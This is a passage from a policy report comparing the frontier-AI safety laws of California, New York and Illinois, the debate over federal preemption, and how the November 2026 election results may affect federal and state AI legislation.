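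Illinois's provision for accepting a federal standard covers the whole act, while California's covers only incident reporting. Illinois therefore sets a stricter requirement: the federal standard must include independent audits that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own. A federal law that imposed California's duties but required no audits wouldn't qualify. The FRONTIER Act might, since it requires a yearly compliance audit, but Illinois would have to compare the details first. If Congress preempted SB 315 outright, this test wouldn't apply.

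### One national rule or fifty experiments?

The technology industry's main argument for a national rule is cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, told a Washington panel in December that differing state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers values preemption only as a means to a harmonised national approach. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

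That argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier AI. Schruers's example was online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the data companies could use for them. The three frontier laws share their main definitions and don't contradict each other in that way. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, because companies will deploy their frontier models nationwide. A large developer can write one framework, follow New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline everywhere, and hire one auditor.

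OpenAI wants a national rule based on the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It published a federal blueprint on 2 June that would write the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under this approach, each state that copies the same text makes that text more likely to become the national rule. That would reward companies for helping to shape the first laws, including what those laws leave out.

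The case for state experiments is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and told the panel that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". Schruers objected that lawmakers need to define what an AI audit measures before they require one, and Illinois's reference to "generally accepted" standards doesn't define this. But Illinois's audits support Fiefia's point because they will produce evidence Congress could use about what auditors can usefully check.

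Fiefia wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he concedes that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. SB 53 and its successors address those risks. An engineered pathogen released in Ohio could kill people in California whatever California's law requires, so there is a good case for federal rules on frontier models if they are at least as strong as the state ones.

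Alan Butler, EPIC's president, proposes getting both by having Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. This is close to Trahan's floor. It would let the next state improve on the federal rule, as Illinois improved on California's, but it wouldn't give companies the certainty of a single rulebook.

### After the November elections

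Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In June, Axios had predicted that if Democrats retook the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. Her rewrite was a step in that direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte.

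The result makes Congress less likely to pass a law that weakens the states' rules, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger one. Fifty-six senators are fewer than the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

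States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than biological risks from AI. In California, Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that makes SB 813's optional audits compulsory.
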